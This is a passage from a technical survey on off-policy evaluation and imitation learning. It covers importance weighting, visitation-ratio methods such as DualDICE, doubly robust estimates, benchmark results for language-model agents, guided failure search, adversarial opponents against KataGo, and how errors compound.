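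Another remedy is to cap large weights, which reduces variance but adds bias. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) capped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29 per cent of them. Its estimates treat each turn of a conversation as a separate decision, and it does not claim that they are unbiased for whole conversations. In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali (2026) smooths the weights instead of capping them. Aouali adds that correction becomes harder as the number of available actions grows, because the data then contain few examples of each.

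In *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, Bossens and Thomas (2022) leave out the ratios for states in which the choice of action hardly affects the return. The variance then grows exponentially with the number of visits to the remaining states instead of with the full horizon. This cut the variance in all four of their test tasks. A researcher measuring a divergence would need a different rule for which states to leave out, because an action that makes no difference to the reward may still lead to histories on which the two agents disagree.

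### Ratios of visitation distributions

All these weights depend on how an agent reached its present situation. If a state contains everything relevant to what happens next, the route no longer matters, and the researcher can weight each state by how much more often the target agent visits it. Write v(sₜ) for the probability of being in state sₜ at step t:

D = Σₜ E_data[ v_target(sₜ) / v_data(sₜ) × d(sₜ) ]

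Estimating a return also requires multiplying each reward by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action at that step, but not by the product of the ratios from earlier steps.

The gain can be very large, for example when a learned agent errs at 10 per cent of steps on the path but always recovers at the next step. Its 10,000 episodes are unlikely to include a perfect one, so weights for whole episodes are useless. But about 910,000 of its million steps are on the path, and all of those provide information about the situations the optimal agent encounters. The gain disappears for the agent that never recovers, because it can be on the path at step 80 only if it has made no earlier errors. The method also doesn't help when the data come from the optimal agent, which never visits the states off the path.

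The researcher has to estimate the ratio, which Xie and colleagues do one step at a time. They count how often the data agent reaches each state. They then use the target agent's estimated visits at the current step, and only the ratio for the latest action, to estimate how often it would reach each state at the next step. They prove that the mean squared error grows at most in proportion to H³/n for n episodes of H steps, or to H/n if the total reward has a fixed limit. The proof assumes that the visitation ratios and the action ratios are bounded.

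Liu, Li, Tang and Zhou (2018) proposed a single ratio for all steps in tasks with no fixed end. They find it from the requirement that the target agent's visits to a state equal its starts there plus its arrivals from elsewhere. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation*, warn that this replaces high variance with potentially high bias, because any error in the estimated ratio affects the result directly.

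DualDICE, which Nachum and colleagues published in 2019, is the best-known of a family of methods that learn the ratio by minimising a loss. The function x that minimises

½ E_data[ x² ] − E_target[ x ]

is exactly the ratio of the two visitation distributions. The second term seems to require the target agent's data. DualDICE avoids this by writing x as the difference between another function's value now and its discounted expected value at the next step. Summed over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, as they do in the performance difference lemma, and only the value at the start remains. The researcher therefore needs recorded transitions, starting states and the target policy, but not the data policy's probabilities. Chen, Pacchiano and Paschalidis (2024), in *Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation*, adapt the idea to episodes of H steps, using the estimated ratio at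 each step to learn the next one.

In the usual measurement on language models, the state is the whole text so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the visitation ratio is the same product of token ratios as before, and using it offers no improvement. Xie and colleagues cite a proof by Jiang and Li that when the state is the full history, no method can avoid exponential growth of the error with the horizon.

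### Predicted values and doubly robust estimates

A researcher can also predict the total reward or distance instead of using weights. *Fitted Q evaluation* trains a function Q̂(h, a) to predict the total from history h onward if the agent takes action a and the target agent then continues. For each recorded step, the function is trained to match the reward at that step plus its current prediction for the next history, with the target agent choosing the next action. After many rounds of training, the estimate is the average prediction at the start of an episode. A *world model* instead predicts the environment's responses, and the researcher runs the target agent inside the simulation.

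Both approaches have low variance and do not need the data agent's probabilities. Their bias comes from histories that the data do not cover, where the prediction is a guess. A model trained on the optimal agent's episodes has no examples of states off the path. If it treats those states like the ones on the path, it predicts about 1 error per episode for all three learned agents.

*Doubly robust* estimates combine predictions with weights. Jiang and Li (2016) gave the version for sequences of decisions, in which V̂(h) is the average of Q̂(h, a) over the target policy's actions:

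estimate = average of V̂(h₁) + Σₜ wₜ × [ rₜ + V̂(hₜ₊₁) − Q̂(hₜ, aₜ) ]

The term in square brackets is the prediction's error at a recorded step. The correction removes the bias if the weights are exact and there is overlap, however poor the predictions are, and it averages zero if the predictions are exact, even with poor weights. For a divergence, the distance replaces the reward rₜ. Thomas and Brunskill (2016) added a self-normalised version and a method that blends the weighted estimate with a model's prediction.

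Tang and colleagues derive a similar estimate with visitation ratios and show that its bias is the average product of the error in the ratio and the error in the predicted values. If both errors are 0.1 everywhere, the bias is 0.01. But the variance may not fall, because the correction adds noise.

The protection disappears when overlap is weak. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) prove in *OTROPE* that if the weights are close to zero in nearly every dataset, the correction is too. Suppose a model that grades answers scores them all 0.3 too low, and the weights average 0.05. The correction then adds only 0.015, leaving an error of 0.285.

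### Estimating the distance to an optimal policy

Khattar, Ding and colleagues use DualDICE to estimate a KL divergence to an optimal policy (*A CMDP-within-online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Their agent learns a series of tasks with safety limits, and they look for a starting policy that lets it learn each new task quickly. Their bound on lost reward and safety violations grows with the forward KL between the task's optimal policy and the starting policy, averaged over the states the optimal policy visits.

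They have neither the optimal policy nor its visitation distribution. After each task they have a trained policy, which is not quite optimal, and records from the many versions of the agent that acted during training. They use the trained policy as a reference agent and estimate its visitation distribution from those records. Write K(v, p) for the KL between policy p and the starting policy, averaged over visitation distribution v. A star marks the optimal policy and its visits, p̂ is the trained policy, v is its true visitation distribution and v̂ is DualDICE's estimate of v. The error then splits into three parts:

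K(v⋆, p⋆) − K(v̂, p̂) = [K(v⋆, p⋆) − K(v, p⋆)] + [K(v, p⋆) − K(v̂, p⋆)] + [K(v̂, p⋆) − K(v̂, p̂)]

The first bracket is the error from averaging over the states the trained policy visits instead of those the optimal policy visits. The second is DualDICE's error. The third comes from comparing the starting policy with the trained policy's choices instead of the optimal ones. Khattar and colleagues prove that the first and third shrink with longer training, although their theorem does not specify how fast. The second depends on how well DualDICE's functions can represent the ratio and how well the optimisation works. A larger network helps with representation but makes the optimisation harder.

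Anyone who uses a reference agent in place of an optimal one faces the same three errors, and a better correction method reduces only the second. The estimate also requires the starting policy to give every action at least a small probability, because otherwise the KL could be infinite. Khattar and colleagues' main experiments compare rewards and safety violations in simulated tasks, so they test the accuracy of the KL estimates only indirectly.

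### Benchmark results

Corrections work well when the two policies are similar. *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested several corrections in Windy GridWorld, a small task where an agent crosses a grid while wind pushes it off course. Both policies mostly followed the same rule, but the data policy acted at random 20 per cent of the time and the target policy 10 per cent, so no action was more than 1.125 times as likely under the target policy as under the data policy. On the smallest dataset, the typical error in the estimated return was 2.9 with a fitted value function alone, 0.64 with per-decision weights, 0.49 with self-normalised ones and 0.17 with a doubly robust estimate. The paper's own refinements reduced it to 0.09.

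Voloshin and colleagues later tested a wider range of methods under the same conditions in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and reported that the results contradicted several common beliefs about which kind of method does best. Fu and colleagues published the DOPE benchmark in 2021. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it compares six baseline methods on the error in the estimated return and on how much return a user loses by relying on the estimates to pick a policy.

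Weighting has performed much worse on language models. *Causal Judge Evaluation* compared 13 methods on 4,961 prompts and five policies. Self-normalised weights ranked only 38 per cent of policy pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A technique for stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1 per cent of the data to over 80 per cent, but ranking accuracy was still only 47 per cent. Generating new answers from each policy and scoring them with a calibrated automatic judge ranked 94.4 per cent of pairs correctly. Combining the two approaches in a doubly robust estimator gave 94.1 per cent, so adding the weights did not help.

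The path shows that an estimate can be useless despite a large effective sample size. When every weight is 0.37, the effective sample size is the full 10,000, because the formula measures only how equal the weights are and does not account for episodes missing from the data.

Xiang and colleagues used human ratings of other models' answers to estimate how often people would prefer a target model's answers to those of its opponents. With GPT-4 as the target, importance sampling was off by 0.414 on a scale from 0 to 1. This error varied by only about 0.002 between repetitions, so rerunning the analysis would not have exposed it. A doubly robust estimate was off by 0.088, and their own method by 0.049. Their method converts answers into numerical vectors that reflect meaning and gives more weight to rated answers that resemble the target model's. The comparison puts importance sampling at some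 disadvantage, because the models' token probabilities were unavailable and the probability ratios it uses had to be estimated with a classifier.

The most direct evidence on agents that act over many turns comes from Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. In their four benchmarks, agents answer questions by searching, carry out science experiments in a text-based world, do household tasks and shop online. In most cases they took one trained agent and made four weaker versions by replacing a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its actions with random ones. They then used each method to rank the versions from only another agent's recorded episodes. The table gives the rank correlation with the true order, where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one.

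| Method | Mean over six comparisons | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Value function of the data agent | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The ratios of the agents' trajectory probabilities spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Liu and colleagues attribute the positive results for self-normalised weights to ties caused by numbers too small for the computer to represent. Their world model did best, but five of the six comparisons involved only five versions of an agent, and in one of those five the 95 per cent interval for its correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Ranking an agent against versions of itself that act at random is also easier than ranking agents of similar quality, and a ranking can be correct even when the estimated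 returns are inaccurate.

In all three language-model studies, the best method used the target agent's own output. *Causal Judge Evaluation* generated new answers, Xiang and colleagues took the target models' answers from existing datasets, and Liu and colleagues had the agent choose actions in a simulated environment. The other agent's recordings supplied the ratings or the environment's responses, which are expensive to collect. This is a narrower use of old data than in the third view, and the studies give little support for estimating a long-horizon average by reweighting text from a substantially different model.

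### Checks before relying on an estimate

A careful user first checks whether the data agent could have produced the target agent's behaviour. If the data come from a deterministic optimal agent and the target makes mistakes, the data agent could not have, and no further calculation is needed.

If overlap is possible, the next check is the average weight before normalising or capping. An average well below 1 suggests that the data leave out much of what the target agent does. Checking the average at each step shows how far into an episode the estimate is usable. The effective sample size and the largest weight show whether a few episodes dominate the estimate, but good values do not mean that the data cover the target agent's behaviour.

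*Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes a way to check whether recorded answers are typical of the target language model. It sets a limit on log loss per token that 90 per cent of the target model's own answers meet, and counts a recorded answer as typical if it meets the same limit. The paper advises against relying on weighted data unless at least 70 per cent of the recorded answers are typical. For target models that differed meaningfully from the model that produced the recorded answers, between 19 and 49 per cent were typical.

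Another useful check is to run the method on a case with a known answer. If the target and data policies are the same, every weight should be 1. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a copy of the data model had an effective sample size of only 26 per cent, which pointed to errors in the token probabilities. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020) describes a stronger test that requires data from two policies. Users estimate the second policy's return from the first policy's data, then compare the estimate with the average return in the second policy's own data.

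Estimated probabilities and predictions need to be checked. The health-coaching study had to reconstruct the data policy's probabilities and found an average calibration error of 0.157 for the choice of tool and 0.050 for the choice of style. In *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?*, Sun, Chan and colleagues (2024) train several reward predictors on the same data and compare their predictions for the target policy's actions. Wide disagreement means the data contain too little evidence about those actions. Their method covers single decisions, and predictors that share a wrong assumption can still give similar predictions.

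The most reliable check is to run the target agent for a small number of episodes, where that is safe. On the 100-step path, 100 episodes from the learned agent that never recovers would give an estimate of about 37 errors per episode, with a standard error of just under 4. A million reweighted episodes from the optimal agent would still give an estimate below 1.

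## The case for choosing data to cover more situations

A researcher who runs the learned agent for a few episodes to check a reweighted estimate can also pool those episodes with the optimal agent's. This is the simplest form of the fourth view, which holds that neither agent's usual behavior should determine which situations a comparison covers. More ambitious forms choose actions in each episode to make the data more informative, or search for situations where the learned agent fails.

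### Half the trajectories from each agent

Suppose each agent produces half of the episodes. A trajectory's probability in the pooled data is then:

M(trajectory) = ½ P⋆(trajectory) + ½ P(trajectory)

Every episode is at least half as likely under M as under either P or P⋆, so the importance weights for either agent are at most 2. The weights average 1, so their squares average at most 2, and the effective sample size is at least about half the number of episodes.

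On the 100-step path, about 6,830 of 10,000 pooled episodes are perfect. To estimate the learned agent's average number of errors, the researcher gives each perfect episode a weight of 0.54 and every other episode a weight of 2. For the agent that never recovers, this correctly gives 37.2 errors. To estimate how many errors the learned agent would make in the optimal agent's situations, the researcher changes the weights to 1.46 and 0. The learned agent has a 0.01 chance of error at each of the 100 steps in a perfect episode, so this correctly gives 1 error. The effective sample size is about 6,830 in both cases.

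Pooling helps less when the agents have few trajectories in common. If the learned agent errs at 10 per cent of steps, nearly all the weights are close to 2 or 0, and the pooled data are no more useful than two separate samples of 5,000. The learned agent still has to run, but it can supply less than half the data. If it supplies a tenth, the weights towards it are at most 10. Hesterberg described such "defensive mixtures" in 1995.

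The limit of 2 on an episode's weight holds only if one agent acts for the whole episode. Some versions of DAgger instead choose between the expert and the learned agent at random at every step. The limit then applies to each step's ratio, so the weight of a 100-step episode could reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Pooled data also lead to a divergence that treats the agents symmetrically, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

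JS = ½ KL(P⋆ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P ‖ M)

JS is the average amount of information that one episode from the pool gives about which agent produced it. It is always finite, because neither agent is more than twice as likely as the pool to produce any given trajectory. Its maximum is log 2, or 0.69, which it reaches when every episode shows with certainty which agent produced it.

On the path, the perfect episode has a probability of 1 under the optimal agent, 0.366 under the learned agent and 0.683 in the pool. The two halves of the calculation are:

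KL(P⋆ ‖ M) = log(1 / 0.683) = 0.381

KL(P ‖ M) = 0.366 × log(0.366 / 0.683) + 0.634 × log 2 = 0.211

JS is their average, 0.30, whereas reverse KL is infinite for the same agents. But JS is 0.30 for all three learned agents, because an observer can identify who was acting from a single error, and nothing after it adds information. JS also stops being informative as episodes get longer. On a path of 1,000 steps, an agent that errs 1 per cent of the time has a JS of 0.69, almost the same as an agent that is wrong at every step. The researcher can distinguish these agents with the pooled data, but only by using another distance, such as the number of errors.

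### Choosing actions to improve the estimate

A researcher who wants only the learned agent's average performance may still estimate it more accurately by choosing some of the agent's actions. *Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that takes action A with probability 0.2 and action B with probability 0.8. In five visits to the same state, the expected split is one A and four Bs, but the agent's random choices produce that split only 41 per cent of the time. A researcher who picks the actions can produce it every time. The resulting data are off-policy, but their proportions usually match the agent's policy better than data from the agent's own choices would.

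The same reasoning applies when some data has already been collected. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between an action that earns 2 points and one that earns 4, so its expected return is 3. In the first three episodes, it happens to choose the 2-point action twice and the 4-point action once. If it chooses as usual in the fourth episode, the expected average over all four is 2.75, but if the researcher makes it take the 4-point action, the average is exactly 3.

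Robust On-Policy Sampling (ROS) automates this choice. Before each action, it calculates which change to the agent's parameters would make the recorded actions more probable, then moves the original parameters one step in the opposite direction. The adjusted policy, which is less likely to pick actions that are over-represented in the data, chooses the next action. After collecting the data, the researcher takes a plain average over the episodes, without importance weights.

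In a small task, ROS with a very large step size always picks the most under-represented action. Zhong and colleagues prove that no action's count in a state then exceeds its expected value by more than 1. After m visits to the state, the KL divergence between the recorded proportions and the agent's policy shrinks in proportion to 1/m², compared with 1/m for random choices.

Zhong and colleagues tested ROS on a bandit with 30 arms, a small grid and two versions of CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Each method collected about as many steps as 8,200 episodes of average length. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated return over 200 trials, as reported in the paper's appendix.

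| Task | Agent chooses its own actions | ROS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.000206 | 0.000062 | 3.3 times |
| Grid | 0.000268 | 0.000014 | 20 times |
| CartPole | 0.000026 | 0.000010 | 2.6 times |
| CartPole with continuous forces | 0.000044 | 0.000033 | 1.3 times |

With ordinary on-policy data, cutting the error to a twentieth would take about 20 times as many episodes. ROS can also use episodes from a slightly different policy, such as an earlier version of the agent. In the grid, Zhong and colleagues started with 100 such episodes and added new ones. The final error was less than a hundredth as large when they collected the new episodes with ROS as when the agent chose its own actions.

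ROS controls only the randomness in the agent's choices. If most of the noise comes from the environment, the benefit largely disappears, as it did in the bandit when the rewards became noisier. Too large a step size can also make the estimates diverge, as the largest one tested did in CartPole.

Rare actions cause another problem. On the 100-step path, the wrong action has a probability of 0.01 at each step, so it becomes the most under-represented action as soon as one episode takes the correct action there. With a very large step size, ROS would therefore make one of the early episodes go wrong at each step. For the agent that never recovers, the first 100 episodes would average about 50 errors each, but the true average is 37. One hundred ordinary on-policy episodes would usually come within 4 of the true average. The imbalance fades over thousands of episodes, but an estimate from a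 small sample could be badly wrong.

Another approach is to collect data that is less typical of the agent and correct for the difference with importance weights. In *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017) showed that a well-chosen data policy can give unbiased estimates with a lower mean squared error than running the agent itself. Suppose the agent errs 1 per cent of the time at a single step, and a researcher wants to estimate the expected number of errors. If the data policy always errs, each episode contains one error with a weight of 0.01. Every episode therefore gives an estimate of exactly 0.01, so one episode is enough.

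Liu, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, derive the best data policy for tasks with many steps:

data policy's probability of action a ∝ π(a | s) × √u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) measures how much noise the action adds to the estimate, including noise from later steps. The data policy can skip an action if its u is zero, as the policy in the one-step example skips the correct action. This relaxes the usual overlap condition without introducing bias.

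Liu and colleagues combine this policy with predicted values, much as a doubly robust estimate does. In grid tasks with up to 27,000 states, their estimates had a little over a quarter of the variance of ordinary on-policy estimates. In five simulated robot tasks, their method needed between 225 and 492 episodes to match the accuracy of 1,000 on-policy episodes. But both u and the predicted values have to come from earlier data, and Liu and colleagues recommend on-policy evaluation when there is very little earlier data.

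The approach may also reduce the number of episodes needed to test many agents. *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, if the agents are similar enough, sharing data from one tailored policy gives each agent a lower-variance estimate than dividing the same total number of episodes among them. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) applies tailored data collection to training, using a separate policy to collect less noisy data for the learning agent.

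A data policy designed in a simulator may work less well in the real environment. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, tested this on randomly generated tasks and an inventory problem. For each method, they changed the environment's responses in whatever way most increased that method's variance. The relative increase was larger for ROS and for the method of Hanna and colleagues than for ordinary on-policy sampling. Chen and colleagues' own method, which trains the data policy against such changes, had the smallest increase. These are worst cases, and a method that starts with a low variance can have a large relative increase and still end up with lower variance than the others. Even so, the results are a reason to keep some ordinary on-policy episodes as a check.

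### Searching for rare failures

Better averages do not help much if a failure is so rare that no test episode contains it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). A typical trained agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than the agent was trained on, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall.

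Their method concentrates on starting conditions likely to make the agent fail, such as an awkward posture or a difficult race track. A network learns to predict the probability of failure from each starting condition. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learns from weaker versions of the agent, saved earlier in training. To find a failure, the researchers draw many starting conditions, run the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until the agent fails.

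Finding a failure this way took a median of 33 episodes for the humanoid, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. In a driving simulator, it took 5 episodes instead of 1,000. Restarting the agent from conditions that had caused failures during training was also often better than random testing, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed in others.

Finding a failure shows that a problem exists but not how often it occurs. If 1 per cent of tracks are difficult, and the agent crashes on 1 per cent of those and never elsewhere, the overall risk is 1 in 10,000. If the researcher tests only difficult tracks, one episode in 100 ends in a crash, and weighting each crash by 0.01 gives the correct overall risk.

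Uesato and colleagues sampled starting conditions in proportion to their normal frequency times the square root of the predicted risk of failure, which minimises the variance of the estimate if the predictions are right. They weighted the results to correct for this sampling, which keeps the estimate unbiased even when the predictions are poor, provided that every condition in which the agent can fail has a predicted risk above zero. They then counted how many episodes each method needed to come within a factor of 3 of the true risk 95 per cent of the time.

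| Task | Random testing | Guided by predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes |
| Humanoid | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes |

Guided testing also helped to choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 had not failed by the end of random testing, so there was no basis for choosing among those 36. Guided testing identified a version at least three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected.

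The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in similar ways to the finished one. If the finished agent has a new kind of failure, the predicted risk may be far too low in the situations that cause it, and a limited sample will often miss it. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the guided method and using the random result if it contains several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

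### Go programs and trained opponents

In a game, an opponent can lead an agent into situations it would otherwise rarely meet. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) used this to test KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. The researchers trained an opponent, called an adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights.

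The adversary encourages KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting, yet the adversary loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

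KataGo chose all its own moves in these games, so the data are on-policy. The opponent is part of the environment, and changing it changed KataGo's visitation distribution. On-policy data from self-play had not revealed the weakness, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, professionals and enthusiasts had not found it in three years of using KataGo.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against the new version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns adapting to each other over nine rounds of training. The other was a new Go program built on a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network.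 The table shows results for adversaries trained or retrained against each version.

| Version under attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence against ring attacks | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
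| Nine rounds against changing adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program built on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The version from the nine-round experiment lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had already met, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding a new one. A separate adversary, trained from an early checkpoint, beat that version in 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent at 4,096. However, none of the three defences stopped newly trained adversaries, most of which used another variant of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because an opponent that plays exactly like the agent gives it little incentive to explore unusual positions.

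Training an adversary takes a lot of compute, but there are ways to search that take less. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for game situations where an agent does badly, without training an opponent. Any such search gives only a lower bound on an agent's worst-case loss, because a better search may find situations where the agent does worse.

### Whether unlikely situations matter

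Critics can reasonably object that a large divergence in situations the agent hardly ever reaches barely affects its expected performance. By the performance difference lemma, a mistake that loses 100 points but happens in only one episode in a million adds 0.0001 to regret. A score that counts every situation equally could therefore rank a good agent below a worse one that errs in common situations.

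A rare mistake can dominate the expected return if it is severe enough. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which a single accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. A car that crashes once in 50 million miles then has a negative expected return. It would still have an 82 per cent chance of completing a 10-million-mile test without an accident, and its average return in that test would look excellent. Here the goal of searching for failures is still to estimate expected return, and importance weights are used to convert the results back into an average.

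The frequency of a situation can also change after the test. Ring-shaped groups were rare in KataGo's games until people learned to create them on purpose, after which anyone who knew the method could produce one in almost every game. Importance weights could not have predicted this from earlier games, because they correct for a change in the agent's policy and are valid only if the environment stays the same. An adversary's win rate is therefore relevant to anyone whose opponents, customers or attackers can learn from the agent's mistakes, although it does not estimate KataGo's results against ordinary players.

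## Whether small errors on the optimal agent's data grow in practice

The agent that never recovers makes 1 error per episode on the optimal agent's data and 37 on its own. If most trained agents behave like that one, researchers need on-policy data to measure how good an agent is. But if most recover quickly, recordings of the optimal agent give nearly the same answer and cost less. Supporters of on-policy and off-policy data disagree about which case is typical. Theory can show how much errors could grow under given assumptions, but only experiments can show how often errors grow in practice. The most careful experiments so far are on language models from 2026.

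### The worst case with a limited number of states

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* considers a task with S states, H steps and up to 1 point per step, in which a deterministic expert may follow a different rule at each step. The learner has N recorded episodes and copies the expert in every state they contain. Its errors on the expert's data therefore come only from states missing from the recordings.

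If the expert visits a state at a given step with probability p, the chance that all N recordings miss it and the expert then visits it in a new episode is p(1 − p)^N, which never exceeds about 0.37/N. Summed over S states, the error rate per step is at most about 0.37 × S/N. By the εH² theorem, regret is then at most on the order of SH²/N.

The paper proves that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. In a state missing from the recordings, the learner has no data on what the expert would do or where each action leads, so it has to guess. In the hardest tasks, a wrong guess leads to further errors later in the episode. Doubling the horizon then requires four times as many recordings to keep the loss the same. The same limit holds for a learner that acts for N episodes and can query the expert throughout, so querying is no better than copying in the worst case.

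A learner that knows where each action leads can plan its way back after a mistake. For this case, the paper gives a method whose regret is at most of the order of SH^1.5/N. For 100 steps, that rate is a tenth of the SH²/N rate for a learner without this knowledge. The lower bound is consistent with Foster and colleagues' theorem, whose limit also grows with H² when each step needs its own rule.

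### Faster growth when actions are continuous

When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, errors can grow much faster. Suppose a controller has to hold a vehicle at position 0, where the expert always keeps it. At that position, the learned agent's error moves the vehicle by 0.001 per step. If the agent's corrections shrink any displacement by 10 per cent at each step, the displacement levels off at 0.01. If the corrections are slightly wrong and any displacement grows by 5 per cent at each step, the displacement reaches 2.6 after 100 steps and 346 after 200. The expert's data contain only position 0, so the error measured on them is 0.001 per step in both cases.

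Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such growth can occur even in tasks where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody steers and when the expert does. With enough recordings, a learner can make its error on the expert's data arbitrarily small. But if its policy is smooth and either deterministic or equally noisy in every state, its error in use can still be larger by a factor of the order of 1.05^H, up to a fixed ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result holds for every training method that uses only the expert's recordings.

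The proof uses two environments that a learner cannot distinguish using the recordings, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections are right for its own environment but would amplify errors in the other, so a learner that copies them will be unstable in one of the two. Doing nothing would be safe in both environments, but it would not imitate either expert.

Foster and colleagues' theorem gives no useful guarantee here, because it depends on how often two agents choose exactly the same action. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can estimate a smooth function to within 1/n from n exact examples and still, with probability 1, differ from it slightly at a new point. A controller accurate to six decimal places could therefore disagree with the expert at every step, in which case the chance of at least one disagreement would be 1 and the squared Hellinger distance would be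 2, its maximum.

Several changes avoid the problem in these examples. In simulations, ordinary copying built up large errors. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, did better. Policies that chose four or eight actions at a time and carried them out without observing the state in between did better still. Doing nothing gave larger errors at first but eventually smaller errors than all the learned policies, because the system was stable without steering. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary copying is safe if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over nearby states, which supports the fourth view. If the environment may be unstable, no method that relies only on the expert's recordings can rule out exponential growth in errors.

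They also give a condition under which the expert's data are reliable. If disturbances die away exponentially while the learned agent is in control, and the agent's actions change gradually with the state, its error in use is at most a constant multiple of its error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon. Checking this condition requires a model of the environment or trial runs with the learned agent.

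Many robot controllers now use the same kind of network as language models, so their designers round each action to one of a finite set of values. This makes exact agreement possible again, but the rounding introduces an error of its own. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that for an expert with some randomness in its choices, regret is then at most of the order of

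H × √(log |Π| / n) + H² × ε

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, n is the number of recordings and ε is the average rounding error. The second term grows with the square of the horizon, not exponentially. The result requires an environment in which disturbances die away and policies whose action probabilities change gradually from one state to the next.

Without such smoothness, an agent's error on the expert's data can be tiny even when its loss is large. Cao and Xie construct a case in which a program has learned which values to round to. The average rounding error on the expert's data can be arbitrarily small, but an agent that follows the rounded policy ends up in very different states and loses a fixed share of the reward at every step. More recordings would not help, because the agent already copies the rounded expert perfectly. Evenly spaced values are safer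 because they keep the rounding error small in every state, including those the expert never visits.

### When the student cannot represent the teacher

Language models choose from a finite vocabulary, so the results for continuous actions do not apply to them directly. Zhang and colleagues argue that on-policy training has an advantage for these models mainly because the student cannot represent its teacher, not because errors grow.

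In one set of experiments, the teachers were language models trained further with reinforcement learning, and the students were the original versions of those models, so that the students could represent the teachers. The tests were Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and two sets of mathematics problems. Students that copied the teacher's answers matched its accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. If errors had grown substantially over the length of an answer, the students that copied should have fallen behind. Students did fall well short of sources that they may have been unable to represent, such as a far larger model that solved more than 95 per cent of the problems in one of the mathematics sets.

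Zhang and colleagues also prove that copying can fail in a task with a single step, where errors cannot build up. Suppose only one in C of a teacher's answers uses a method the student could learn. A student with N recordings may then have regret on the order of C × log |Π| / N. If C is 1,000, the student could need about 1,000 times as many recordings as one that can learn from every answer.

On-policy training avoids this shortage because the student generates its own answers and the teacher scores them. This helps only if the teacher gives higher scores to answers that earn a reward. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student with each of two 7-billion-parameter teachers. The student's average score on competition mathematics rose from 25.0 per cent to 32.8 per cent with one teacher and to 27.1 per cent with the other.

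### Changing one factor at a time

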